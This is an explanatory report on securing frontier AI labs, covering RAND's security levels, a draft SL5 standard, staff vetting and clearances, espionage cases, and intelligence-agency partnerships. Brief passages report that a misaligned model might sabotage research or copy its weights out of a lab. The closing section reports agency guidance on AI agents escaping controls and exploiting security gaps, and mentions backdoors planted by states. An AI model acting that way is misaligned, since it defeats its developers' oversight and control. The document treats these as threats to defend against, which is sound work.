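The benchmarks require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker with probability *p* of beating each layer has probability *p*^*k* of beating *k* independent layers. For an attacker who beats any one layer half the time, that is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and about 0.4% with eight. The hard part is making the layers independent. If one administrator can switch off five of the eight, a spy who recruits that administrator faces only three layers, and the chance of success rises to 12.5%.

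The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about whether access to the weights had to be limited to as few as a few dozen people. The top of the scale is therefore a compromise among these experts. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, so nobody had been able to test it.

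The scale also covers only the theft of weights. In July 2026 RAND published a companion scale for algorithmic secrets, with 44 routes of attack and five levels of its own. Its main defence is compartmentation, which means limiting each person's access to the secrets their work requires. The top two levels could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

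### From a benchmark to a standard

The draft SL5 Standard, version 0.1, by Thiergart and colleagues, begins to turn SL5 into engineering requirements. It comes from a non-profit task force whose technical track has about 100 members from labs, government security and data-centre companies.

The assumed attacker is comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Over three years, that is about $333,000 per person per year, enough for salaries and little else. The budget can be this small because the state has spent decades building its hacking tools and access, and can reuse them at little extra cost.

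The draft is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating AI research, which would have a model worth stealing and a rival with strong reasons to slow it down. Thiergart and colleagues also count the model itself as a possible insider, since a misaligned AI might sabotage research or copy itself outside the lab, but this version has no measures designed specifically for that.

The draft is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue's rules are general and leave details for each organisation to fill in. For example, one rule requires two people to approve certain commands but doesn't specify which commands. Under the overlay, a lab would focus on commands that affect its most capable models or the keys protecting them, and one of the two approvers would have to be a specially vetted custodian.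 Security teams that already use the catalogue can see exactly what SL5 would add.

Version 0.1 has 43 controls in ten families.

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people approve sensitive operations on the weights |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software runs beside the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips prove their identity before exchanging data |
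| Physical protection | 3 | Interlocking double doors at every entrance |
| Programme management | 1 | An insider-threat team with legal and personnel staff |
| Personnel security | 3 | A sensitivity level for every job |
| Acquisition | 5 | Contracts that specify security features in chips |
| Supply chain | 9 | X-ray inspection of critical hardware |
| Communications protection | 11 | No connection to any outside network |
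| System integrity | 5 | Chips that refuse unsigned code |

Fourteen of the controls, in the acquisition and supply-chain families, concern what a lab buys and from whom. For ten of those, the draft mostly refers the reader to an existing NIST guide, so its total of 43 controls makes it look more complete than it is. The draft is also voluntary, as are the overlays for AI systems that NIST itself has been preparing.

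### Why the work has to start years early

The draft begins with the measures that take longest, because the task force wants American labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough time to change a lab's password rules, but not to build a shielded data centre or design a new chip.

Chips are probably the hardest part to secure. An AI accelerator, a chip that trains and runs large models, would need to block access by the computer it sits in, encrypt its traffic with other accelerators and resist someone who opens it up. Engineers have to build in these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current products. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial security designs generally don't try to stop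 physical attacks.

A secure site is best planned early. Radio shielding is much easier to put into a wall during construction than to add afterwards, and a lab needs time to vet its staff and train the people who will run the site.

### Where private security starts to need the state

Several controls copy how governments protect their own secrets. The draft borrows building rules from intelligence agencies' secure rooms. These rules call for an unbroken barrier on every side, soundproofing, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Guards would have five minutes to respond to an alarm in a room where sensitive material was outside its containers.

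The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also adopts TEMPEST, the US government's programme for stopping computers from leaking information through electrical and radio signals. Racks that hold the most capable models must cut the power of these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The draft also requires armoured, alarmed cabling for all traffic from the systems that hold the weights, whereas the government's rules for secure rooms require it only for unencrypted traffic.

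A company with enough money can copy a building specification, but some of the best equipment is available only to the government and its contractors, including network encryptors that the NSA certifies for classified traffic. Under the draft, labs would instead chain two commercial encryptors from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose everything. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that is good enough. The government's Trusted Foundry programme, which could supply some secure components, is also closed to companies without government contracts.

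The draft also includes a private version of the government's background questionnaire, but a company can use only records it can lawfully obtain. Thiergart and colleagues concede that labs may need government help with vetting to meet their threat model. They are also unsure about certification. A government body accredits official secure rooms, but under the draft a lab's own security chief would approve the lab's rooms, which may give others little assurance.

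### One experiment in three labs

To find out whether a model's internal activity changes when it gives a false answer, a researcher has to run the model on a few thousand questions and record the numbers it computes along the way.

In a lab at Security Level 2 (SL2), a developer logs in with a hardware key, either at the office or from home over a secure connection. The whole development team has the same access. She may copy the weights to another server, but not to her laptop, and she can change her code as often as she likes. A log she can't edit records her actions, but nobody has to approve them.

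In an SL3 lab, the weights sit in a central store, and a researcher works with them through an interface that makes them hard to copy. She submits her experiment and gets back the results. Someone else may have to authorise her access, and people and software watch for unusual behaviour. If the interface already lets her record the model's internal activity, she loses little time. Otherwise, someone has to add that function and check that it can't leak the weights.

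In an SL5 lab built to the draft standard, a researcher would have to leave her phone outside and pass through two interlocking doors. Unless she held the lab's highest internal clearance, someone who did would have to stay with her. She could try out her code on a less sensitive model in the lab's wider isolated network, but the model she wants to study would be in a "Weight Enclave", a smaller network inside a single building, where nobody may write code interactively. Others would have to test her finished code, and the lab would have to sign it cryptographically, before the chips could run it. Any bug fix would need testing and signing too.

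She would then have to get her results out. Under the draft, each lab sets its own physical cap on how fast data can leave the enclave. At 10 kilobytes per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take more than six years. The same cap would allow about 2,500 tokens (fragments of words) of ordinary text each second.

Her recordings are much bigger than text. A model with 100 layers that produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer generates two megabytes for every token it processes, which would take more than three minutes to send out. She would have to do her analysis inside the enclave and export only a summary, using more code that needs testing and signing. This could easily hurt exploratory safety research more than a big training run, which can use the same code for weeks.

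The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought a cap would protect the weights with little disruption, others that it would be useless and badly damage legitimate work. The effect of a cap seems to depend largely on what the lab needs to send out. A cap causes little disruption if the enclave produces short reports, but if thousands of AI agents there have to send their work to the rest of the lab, the limit may need to be so high that a patient thief could still steal the weights.

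### Where the labs stand now

Labs keep most details of their defences private, partly because they would help an attacker. Public claims about lab security therefore come mainly from people who have worked with the labs.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's outline of its plans, puts the current best practices of frontier labs below SL5. The group expects that, without a change of course, labs will reach SL5 only after AI can automate AI research. Its members include lab security staff, who are well placed to know, but the outline contains no measurements, and the group is seeking support for its own programme. Many of the experts in the 2024 study believed that organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels.

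There is good reason to think that no lab is at SL5, because the standard requires chips with features that manufacturers don't yet sell. It is much harder to tell whether a particular lab is nearer to SL2 or SL3. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. As far as is publicly known, neither leak required a state's resources. But the leaks are weak evidence about the current defences of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, because they happened at other companies.

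The labs' published safety policies are another possible source of evidence. They set out the precautions each company will take as its models become more dangerous. Nevo examined two of them in 2025 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI made no commitment to any specific security measure or benchmark, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both policies were already in their second version, and companies keep revising them, so either may have changed since.

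If DeepMind had done only what it promised, a model that could help kill large numbers of people would have had no dependable protection against a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee. Nevo goes a little too far in concluding that leading companies do not plan to secure their systems robustly. A company may have better security than it is willing to promise in public, although outsiders can hold it only to what it has promised.

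### What SL5 would cost

The most obvious drawback is slower research. At SL5, a lab has to put security well ahead of keeping its systems running. If a crucial system breaks down, engineers may not be allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault, even while everyone else waits.

Labs might also have to change how they train models. They would like to spread large runs over several sites, but each Weight Enclave has to stay in one building, and any transfer above the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training could work if someone carried the updates between sites once a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that distributed training may not be feasible.

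A lab would also lose customers for its best model, because the public can't use a model kept on the SL5 network, which has no connection to the outside world. According to the draft, a model able to automate research will earn more from its work inside the lab than from paying users. That may be right, but if it isn't, a lab that adopts SL5 will have given up much of its income just as its security costs rise.

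Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. It is harder to estimate how many staff would leave, and Thiergart and colleagues do not give a figure. People in the most sensitive jobs would face close monitoring, limits on what they could do after leaving and long days in rooms without phones, and many could easily find work at a competitor with fewer rules. Anyone who left would still know the lab's methods, so unpopular security could cause some of the leaks it was meant to prevent.

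### A national sprint

Nevo, who led the work on the 2024 scale, argues that companies will not pay for such security on their own. One reason is that much of the harm would fall on others. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer. Another is that a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

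He wants the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year national effort covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and support services. Government experts would help labs search their code for weaknesses, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software automatically. Agencies would release some of the anti-tampering technology they have so far kept to themselves. Every three months the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a foreign state might, using zero-days and physical break-ins, and the systems' owners would have to fix the weaknesses the agencies found.

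The buildings would come in stages. After a feasibility study, the government would pay for small secure sites that could run finished models but not train them. Only then would it build full-scale facilities. The government would own these and companies would help operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Some people also conclude that the government should run the AI work itself, but the sprint does not depend on that.

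### Is it worth trying?

SL5 may not arrive in time. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor. If these forecasts are right, the systems SL5 is supposed to protect could exist before the data centres meant to house them. AI executives have been wrong about dates before, and slower AI progress would give the builders more time. But the task force shares the worry about timing, even though its members have every incentive to believe the project can succeed.

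In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND is more hopeful about sites that only run finished models, a task known as inference. The report's design divides the site into strictly separate parts and uses "data diodes", devices that physically let information flow in only one direction. RAND believes builders could start now with proven technology.

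The proposed design would suit a government that wants to use a powerful model safely. It would be much less useful to a lab trying to make the next one, because few people can enter, little data can go in or out, and the software is fixed, while researchers need to change it all the time. The proposal is still a design, and RAND recommends detailed planning and prototypes as the next step.

Other sceptics accept that SL5 is possible but doubt that it is worthwhile. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, security has to save more time than it loses. Suppose a lab leads by eight months and SL5 slows its research by 20%. In a year it loses about 2.4 months of progress. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, SL5 helps the lab stay ahead only if it cuts that year's risk of theft by more than 2.4 ÷ 8, or 30 percentage points. A thief still needs chips to use what it steals, so the threshold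 is probably higher. Sabotage and theft by terrorists are reasons to accept a lower one. The available evidence about spying can't settle the argument, because it doesn't show whether the risk of theft is 5% or 50%.

Nevo replies that the country can develop the tools and buildings now and decide later whether any model is dangerous enough to need them. He argues that having this option does not by itself slow AI down. This is a good answer to the complaint about lost research time but a much weaker one to the complaint about money, because the items that take longest to prepare are also some of the most expensive.

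Somebody also has to decide when to use the option. Nevo's account of competition suggests that each lab will want to wait for the others. The government could make the standard compulsory, and RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce theirs. But even a well-meaning lab may not know that a model needs SL5 until the model has finished training on a less secure network. The small secure sites in the sprint are partly meant to hold models that turn out to be dangerous, in an emergency. They could protect such a model from then on, but could do nothing about a copy that a spy had already taken.

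## Vetting, clearing and watching the staff

From SL3 upward, RAND's security levels assume that some people with access to a lab's secrets may be working against it. Isolating a network does not prevent theft by an employee who is authorized to use it. So labs have begun to vet hires more carefully, limit where staff can go and monitor what they do.

Most of this is recent. By March 2024, Google and Microsoft had run counter-espionage programmes for years, but John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, said some smaller companies he had advised had never thought about spies, according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). By June, Google and OpenAI had tightened their staff screening, and the venture capital firm Sequoia had asked several companies it backs to improve their security, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in the Norwegian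 business newspaper Finansavisen's *«Big tech» frykter Kina-spionasje* (2024).

### Inside the offices

OpenAI now closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and it keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park, California, that is closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) takes these details from a *Financial Times* article sourced to people familiar with the companies' plans.

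The companies also train staff to expect spies. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case a cleaner or kitchen worker is spying, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Some sessions cover "honey pots", agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target. Trainers tell a story about a US diplomat in Russia who turned away a blonde woman sent to his hotel room with champagne. The spies then tried a redhead and, after her, a young man. Anthropic and Google have given staff similar warnings. The effect of this training is hard to judge, because an employee who brushes off a stranger rarely finds out whether the stranger was a spy.

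Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. In a filing before its stock market listing in November 2026, it said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on its employees. Companies list as many risks as they can in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about pressure is weak evidence. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because it describes past events, though Anthropic did not say who was behind the applications.

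One possible threat is North Korea, whose operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, according to *AI Security Priorities*. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the company's computers switched on so that a worker abroad appears to be local. A careful identity check would catch many of these applicants, but not someone like Linwei Ding, who joined Google under his own name and started copying files about three years later.

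### Former spies on the payroll

In 2024, Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping spies. It hired 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Ma reports these counts, which Reuters compiled from data from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforces. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

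Some of the recruits are senior. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and the company has also hired from the CIA. The best-known people from the NSA are Paul Nakasone, a former director of the agency who sits on OpenAI's board, and Dave Luber, its former cybersecurity director, who advises Anthropic on national security. Board members and advisers don't monitor employees themselves, so these appointments are better evidence of the labs' ties to government than of how closely the labs watch their staff.

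The hiring counts have several weaknesses. Ma does not explain how Revelio decided which jobs were counterintelligence jobs. Firms that track hiring rely heavily on online profiles and job adverts, and a former spy may keep a vague profile or none, which would make the counts too low. The counts may also exaggerate the increase, because Revelio told Reuters that labs have begun posting more explicit counterintelligence roles, as The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reported, and some of the new jobs may be old jobs with new titles. The counts also leave out departures and the outside firms that labs pay for the same work. The labs have grown very quickly too, so more counterintelligence staff does not necessarily mean closer watching of each employee. Other evidence, such as the named appointments and the new office rules, suggests that the increase is real, but its size is much less certain.

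Hiring experts also doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to them. Nvidia lost its chief executive the same year it hired those 16 people. "Security teams don't have a veto," said Kathy Lavinder, who recruits for such jobs. Aernout Reijmer, former head of security at the chip-equipment maker ASML, estimated that 90% of the companies he knows ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive.

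### How a US security clearance works

People who want stricter vetting at the labs usually have the government's clearance system in mind. Under that system, a government agency or a company with a facility clearance must sponsor each candidate, and the candidate's job must require access to classified information.

The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire, known for decades as Standard Form 86, about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a crime. In most cases the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks the answers against police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbours. Some agencies add a polygraph test.

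In the next step, adjudication, an official decides whether the facts in the file make the candidate too great a risk. The official applies thirteen published guidelines, on matters such as foreign influence, money, alcohol and past handling of protected information. One bad fact doesn't necessarily lead to refusal, because the official must consider the "whole person", including how long ago something happened and whether it is likely to happen again. If doubt remains, the rules favour refusal. A rejected candidate is normally told why and can appeal.

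The checks continue after approval. The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five or ten years, but it now relies increasingly on automated searches that flag problems such as an arrest or large debts. People with clearances must also report foreign travel and some foreign contacts.

A clearance makes betrayal less likely but does not rule it out. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, held a clearance throughout the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow, and he passed two polygraph tests during that time.

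### The citizenship rule

With very few exceptions, only US citizens can see classified information. Permanent residents cannot get a clearance. The government may give a non-citizen with rare and badly needed skills a "limited access authorization", but this covers only specified information classified no higher than Secret.

This is a big problem for the labs. Mint reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and that much of the world's best AI talent comes from China. The senior Democrat on the House select committee on China said at a June 2026 hearing that 38% of top AI researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin, according to Small Wars Journal's *China’s Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026). Some of those researchers have become American citizens and could apply for a clearance, so the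 rule would exclude a smaller share, though probably still a large one.

A lab with one classified contract can assign the work to a team of citizens and leave other staff in their current roles. But if the government required a clearance for access to model weights or algorithmic secrets, the lab would have to move many researchers off its most important work, possibly including people who invented the methods it was trying to protect.

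A lab would probably need an order from the government to hire only US citizens. US law generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents or refugees for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. A separate law prohibits discrimination by national origin.

Moving in that direction has political support. Several Trump administration officials have called employing Chinese nationals at AI companies a security vulnerability. Mint reported that Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, has raised similar concerns about foreign nationals in general. She worries that spies could learn a lab's plans and partners, though a citizen can pass on the same information.

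The known cases give the citizenship rule only limited support. It would have kept Ding, a Chinese national, out of cleared work, along with Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen with US permanent residence whom prosecutors accuse of bugging OpenAI. But it would not have excluded Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen whom a jury convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia inside Twitter.

### Clearance-like systems outside government

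The background checks that technology companies buy cover little more than criminal records and past employment. *AI Security Priorities* describes two ways to go further. The government could extend security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, in which case the citizenship rule would apply. Or it could carry out only parts of a clearance investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. In either case, *AI Security Priorities* favours several tiers of access, with new checks periodically and whenever an employee gains more control over sensitive information.

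The second option is closer to what the government has offered. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. These could include "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum leaves the details open, including which records the agencies would search and what would happen to an employee they had doubts about.

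Suppose a lab sends the government a researcher's name and an agency replies that it has concerns, but that the reasons are classified. The lab will probably move the researcher to other work, because ignoring the warning would look reckless if anything went wrong. The researcher has then lost a position over evidence that neither they nor the lab has seen. In the government's clearance process, they could at least ask for reasons and appeal. A private system needs a similar procedure, or it will protect people less than the process it copies.

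Private employers would also have fewer vetting tools. They can use only records they can lawfully obtain, and a 1988 federal law bars most of them from screening staff with lie detectors.

It is unclear how high a priority any of this should be. *AI Security Priorities* ranks better background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and leaves them out of its ten most important measures. It also warns that overly strict personnel rules can slow research and put off talented people. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but the interests they disclose are mostly in testing, auditing and monitoring, so they have less to gain from vetting.

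Recruiters of people with security clearances have a more direct interest in vetting. Congress has asked the intelligence agencies for an "AI Security Playbook" that covers clearance decisions and insider threats as well as model weights. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, welcomed the request and predicted a surge in demand for cleared AI staff.

### Five agents among 5,000 staff

A hypothetical lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom secretly work for a foreign state. Its screening programme detects 90% of these agents and wrongly flags 2% of innocent employees, which would be very good for any test of loyalty.

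On average, the programme flags 4.5 of the 5 agents (0.9 × 5) and about 100 of the 4,995 innocent staff (0.02 × 4,995). Each of the roughly 104 people flagged therefore has only about a 4% chance of being an agent, because agents are so rare that a small error rate among everyone else produces most of the alarms.

| Situation | Agents flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an agent |
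|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, one screening | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| 5 agents, second screening of those flagged | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 50 agents, one screening | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| No agents, one screening | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The second row shows why investigators should look further before acting. A second check with the same accuracy clears nearly all the innocent people, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, and often they won't be. If the first check flagged a researcher for having parents in Shanghai, a second investigator who looks at the same parents will probably have the same worry.

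The last row shows that a lab with no spies would still find about 100 suspects. Its managers and security team could easily take them as proof that the programme was needed.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the lab screened everyone each month and the mistakes were independent, about 22% of innocent employees (1 − 0.98<sup>12</sup>), or more than 1,000 people, would come under suspicion at least once a year.

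The average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 of the staff have close relatives in China, and the programme wrongly flags 8% of them but only 0.5% of the other 4,000. The overall rate is still 2%, but 80 of the 100 people wrongly flagged come from one-fifth of the workforce.

In its 2003 review of the polygraph, the US National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test that was probably more accurate than any in use. A threshold that caught eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If examiners changed the threshold so that only about 40 innocent people failed, they would miss eight of the spies.

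Labs still have reason to look for spies. Catching four agents out of five would be an excellent result, and 100 false alarms may be tolerable if each leads to a short, discreet review. They are much harder to defend if each leads to a suspension or to lasting rumours among colleagues. The risk of false alarms is also a reason to prefer checks on behaviour to checks on background. Plenty of innocent people have relatives abroad, but very few upload hundreds of confidential files to a personal account, as Ding did.

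### What suspicion costs

The United States has already tried a broad campaign against Chinese trade-secret theft and spying, the Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018. Prosecutors also used it against academics who had failed to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications, and several of those cases collapsed. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of the initiative's cases. Nearly 90% of the 148 defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. The low conviction figure partly reflects cases that were still open and defendants who were abroad, out of the courts' reach. A programme aimed at Chinese state espionage will also tend to investigate people with ties to China, so the share of defendants of Chinese heritage does not prove bias by itself. The failed cases against academics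 are stronger evidence that prosecutors were treating paperwork offences as a sign of something worse.

For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not go. But publication records showed growing numbers of Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States to China. The pandemic and generous offers from Chinese universities probably account for some of those moves.

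Asian American groups cite this history when they discuss new security measures. At the June hearing, John Yang, president of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, said suspicion based on ethnicity drives away talent and so harms national security. He asked Congress to base its policies on specific evidence of conduct, to avoid treating administrative errors as crimes, and to aim restrictions at actual signs of control by a foreign government. He also asked for protections against bias, fair procedures for the accused, and money for language access and education. The committee's senior Democrat said the China Initiative had ended after it was found to target Chinese American scientists unfairly. When the Justice Department closed the programme, it conceded only that it had helped create a harmful perception of bias, and it defended its prosecutors' motives.

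By 2024, similar suspicion had reached technology companies, where the *Financial Times* reported growing xenophobia, according to Finansavisen. How much talent the AI labs have lost as a result is unknown. Evidence from universities is only a rough guide, because labs can pay far more and their staff do not depend on federal grants.

### The case for asking about foreign ties

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the select committee, said that the Chinese Communist Party pressures people of Chinese descent abroad through their relatives, business interests and immigration worries. If so, someone could turn a loyal engineer with a spotless record into a source by threatening her parents. A rule based only on conduct could miss this danger, because the evidence would appear only after she had given something away.

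This is the best argument for asking about family abroad, and the clearance system has long accepted it. Having relatives in a hostile country differs from having ancestors from there, since an American whose family left China three generations ago may have no relatives there now. In practice, though, a question about relatives in China will mostly affect people born there.

Once the lab has the answer, it could treat the engineer as a suspect and keep her off important work. Or it could treat her as a possible victim, tell her in confidence whom to call if someone threatens her family, and promise that she won't lose her job for reporting a threat. The second approach fits Moolenaar's own account better. It may also catch more spies, because an employee who expects to lose her job for reporting a threat has a strong reason to keep quiet.

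Other arguments at the hearing were less useful for deciding how a lab should screen people. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said China gains about $600 billion a year in wealth and knowledge from the United States. That figure covers the whole economy, so it is almost no help in estimating how many lab employees are agents.

### China's travel limits

China also treats its AI researchers as a security matter, but it worries more about what they might take abroad. Top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel overseas, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Beijing has long controlled travel by nuclear scientists, leading academics and executives of state companies, but extending this to private firms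 is new. Officials decide who needs approval by how important they think each person is to the country, and it is unclear how many people they have chosen.

In September officials began telling some founders and executives in AI and chips that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Rules that took effect the same month let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Most of what is known about the limits on AI staff comes from unnamed sources.

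These controls came as Beijing was fighting the loss of Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. Beijing demanded that the American company Meta unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. Bloomberg's sources did not say that the Manus case led to the travel limits, but in both cases officials feared losing technology and people.

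An American lab can restrict an employee's access or fire her, but it cannot stop her from leaving the country, and she can quit if she finds the rules unbearable. A Chinese engineer on the government's list stays under restrictions even after changing employers. The Chinese system should therefore be better at keeping listed experts at home, but it also gives ambitious young engineers a reason to go abroad before they become important enough to be listed.

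That ought to help American labs, which could hire those engineers. But if the United States makes them unwelcome at the same time, many will stay in China or go to a third country. American officials who want to weaken China's AI industry would be helping it keep its staff.

### Would a vetted workforce dissent less?

Vetting might change how people at a lab think, as well as who works there. What follows is largely conjecture based on general reasoning and a few cases from other fields.

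It could happen partly through selection. People who dislike government secrecy, or who have spent their lives moving between countries, may not apply to a lab that questions them about their friends and finances. The lab would end up with staff who are more alike and perhaps more comfortable with military work. Former intelligence officers could have the same effect on its culture, though 33 recruits at Anthropic are few in a company of thousands.

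A researcher who needs official approval to keep her job also has more to lose from a quarrel with her employer or the government. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, lost his clearance in 1954 after a hearing that examined, among other things, his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Other scientists could see that disagreement might put their own clearances at risk. The same worry might deter an AI lab employee from becoming a whistleblower, or even from telling a manager that a model is unsafe.

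But people with clearances do dissent. In July 1945, seventy Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan before offering it a chance to surrender. Their security status helped the authorities contain the protest, since the petition had to be sent through official channels and never reached Truman.

Vetting could even make some kinds of dissent easier. Managers may speak more frankly about dangerous results with colleagues they trust, and those colleagues need to know about the results before they can object to them.

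A lab could test some of this by surveying staff anonymously before and after it introduces stricter vetting, asking whether they have raised a safety concern in the past year and whether they would do so again. Comparing teams that came under the new rules at different times would help separate the effect of vetting from other changes at the company. Someone the security team does not control would have to run the survey, or the most worried employees would probably not answer honestly.

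## What intelligence agencies do with and for AI labs

US intelligence agencies can now help AI labs vet staff, among other services. They also test the labs' new models and use them in their own work. The NSA, which spies abroad and helps defend the government's most sensitive networks, does all three.

| Role | What a company hands over | What it gets back | Who else may see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
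| Protecting the lab | Details of its defences, weak points and suspected intruders | Warnings, practice attacks, technical help | Other agencies; general advice is often public |
| Testing a model | Early access, sometimes with safeguards reduced | A list of flaws, a bare verdict or nothing | Sometimes the public if CAISI runs the test; officials with clearances if the NSA does |
| Using a model | A working model for government staff | Payment | Agency staff, who need not tell the company what they do with it |

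### Protecting the labs

Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director and later an OpenAI board member, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023. Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* described its customers as national security systems and the defence industry. In April 2024 the centre and several allied agencies published advice on deploying AI securely, but it was for organisations that run AI built by others.

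In December 2025, Congress used Section 6601 to give the centre the job of writing anti-theft guidance for AI developers. Companies are free to ignore it. Even a lab that follows general advice, such as isolating a network, won't learn from it that Chinese hackers have been studying the firm that maintains its cooling system.

Besides vetting, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 allows the agencies to share threat intelligence with willing companies, stage joint practice attacks, help secure data centres and support security research that companies cannot do alone. They may also give labs the kind of technical support that defence contractors get. The memorandum names distillation as one of the dangers. The agencies could be quite useful against it, because a rival that spreads its requests over several American labs may look harmless to each of them.

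Suppose a lab notices strange logins and sends the records to the NSA. The agency recognises one of the servers because it has been watching the same hackers abroad, and it tells the lab to block them. The lab gets information it could not have bought from a security company, and in the process the NSA learns how the lab arranges its network and perhaps who some of its customers are. The memorandum sets no specific limits on how long an agency may keep such records or which other agencies may see them.

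Former officials, including David Feith, who had worked at the National Security Council, told the House Intelligence Committee in July that the agencies were doing too little for the labs. They spoke before the memorandum's 3 October deadline for the agencies to develop their partnerships. The Nvidia affair lends their complaint some support, since officials reportedly never warned the company's chief executive about Alice Huang. But better partnerships may not ensure such warnings, because an agency will sometimes prefer to keep watching a suspect rather than alert the company.

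### When the danger comes from the model

In October the agencies extended their advice to a different threat, AI agents that escape a lab's controls during training or testing. The NSA, the standards institute NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, published ten voluntary practices for labs. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that labs should expect agents to find and exploit security gaps often, and should restrict any channel through which an agent could copy model weights.

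The document covers "uninstructed" actions, meaning ones that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. If a foreign state has hidden a backdoor in the model, any misbehaviour it causes counts as instructed and falls outside the main definition. The distinction is useful for deciding what went wrong, but engineers will rarely know in the first hour which kind of incident they have, so they would need to contain the agent while preserving evidence of possible sabotage.

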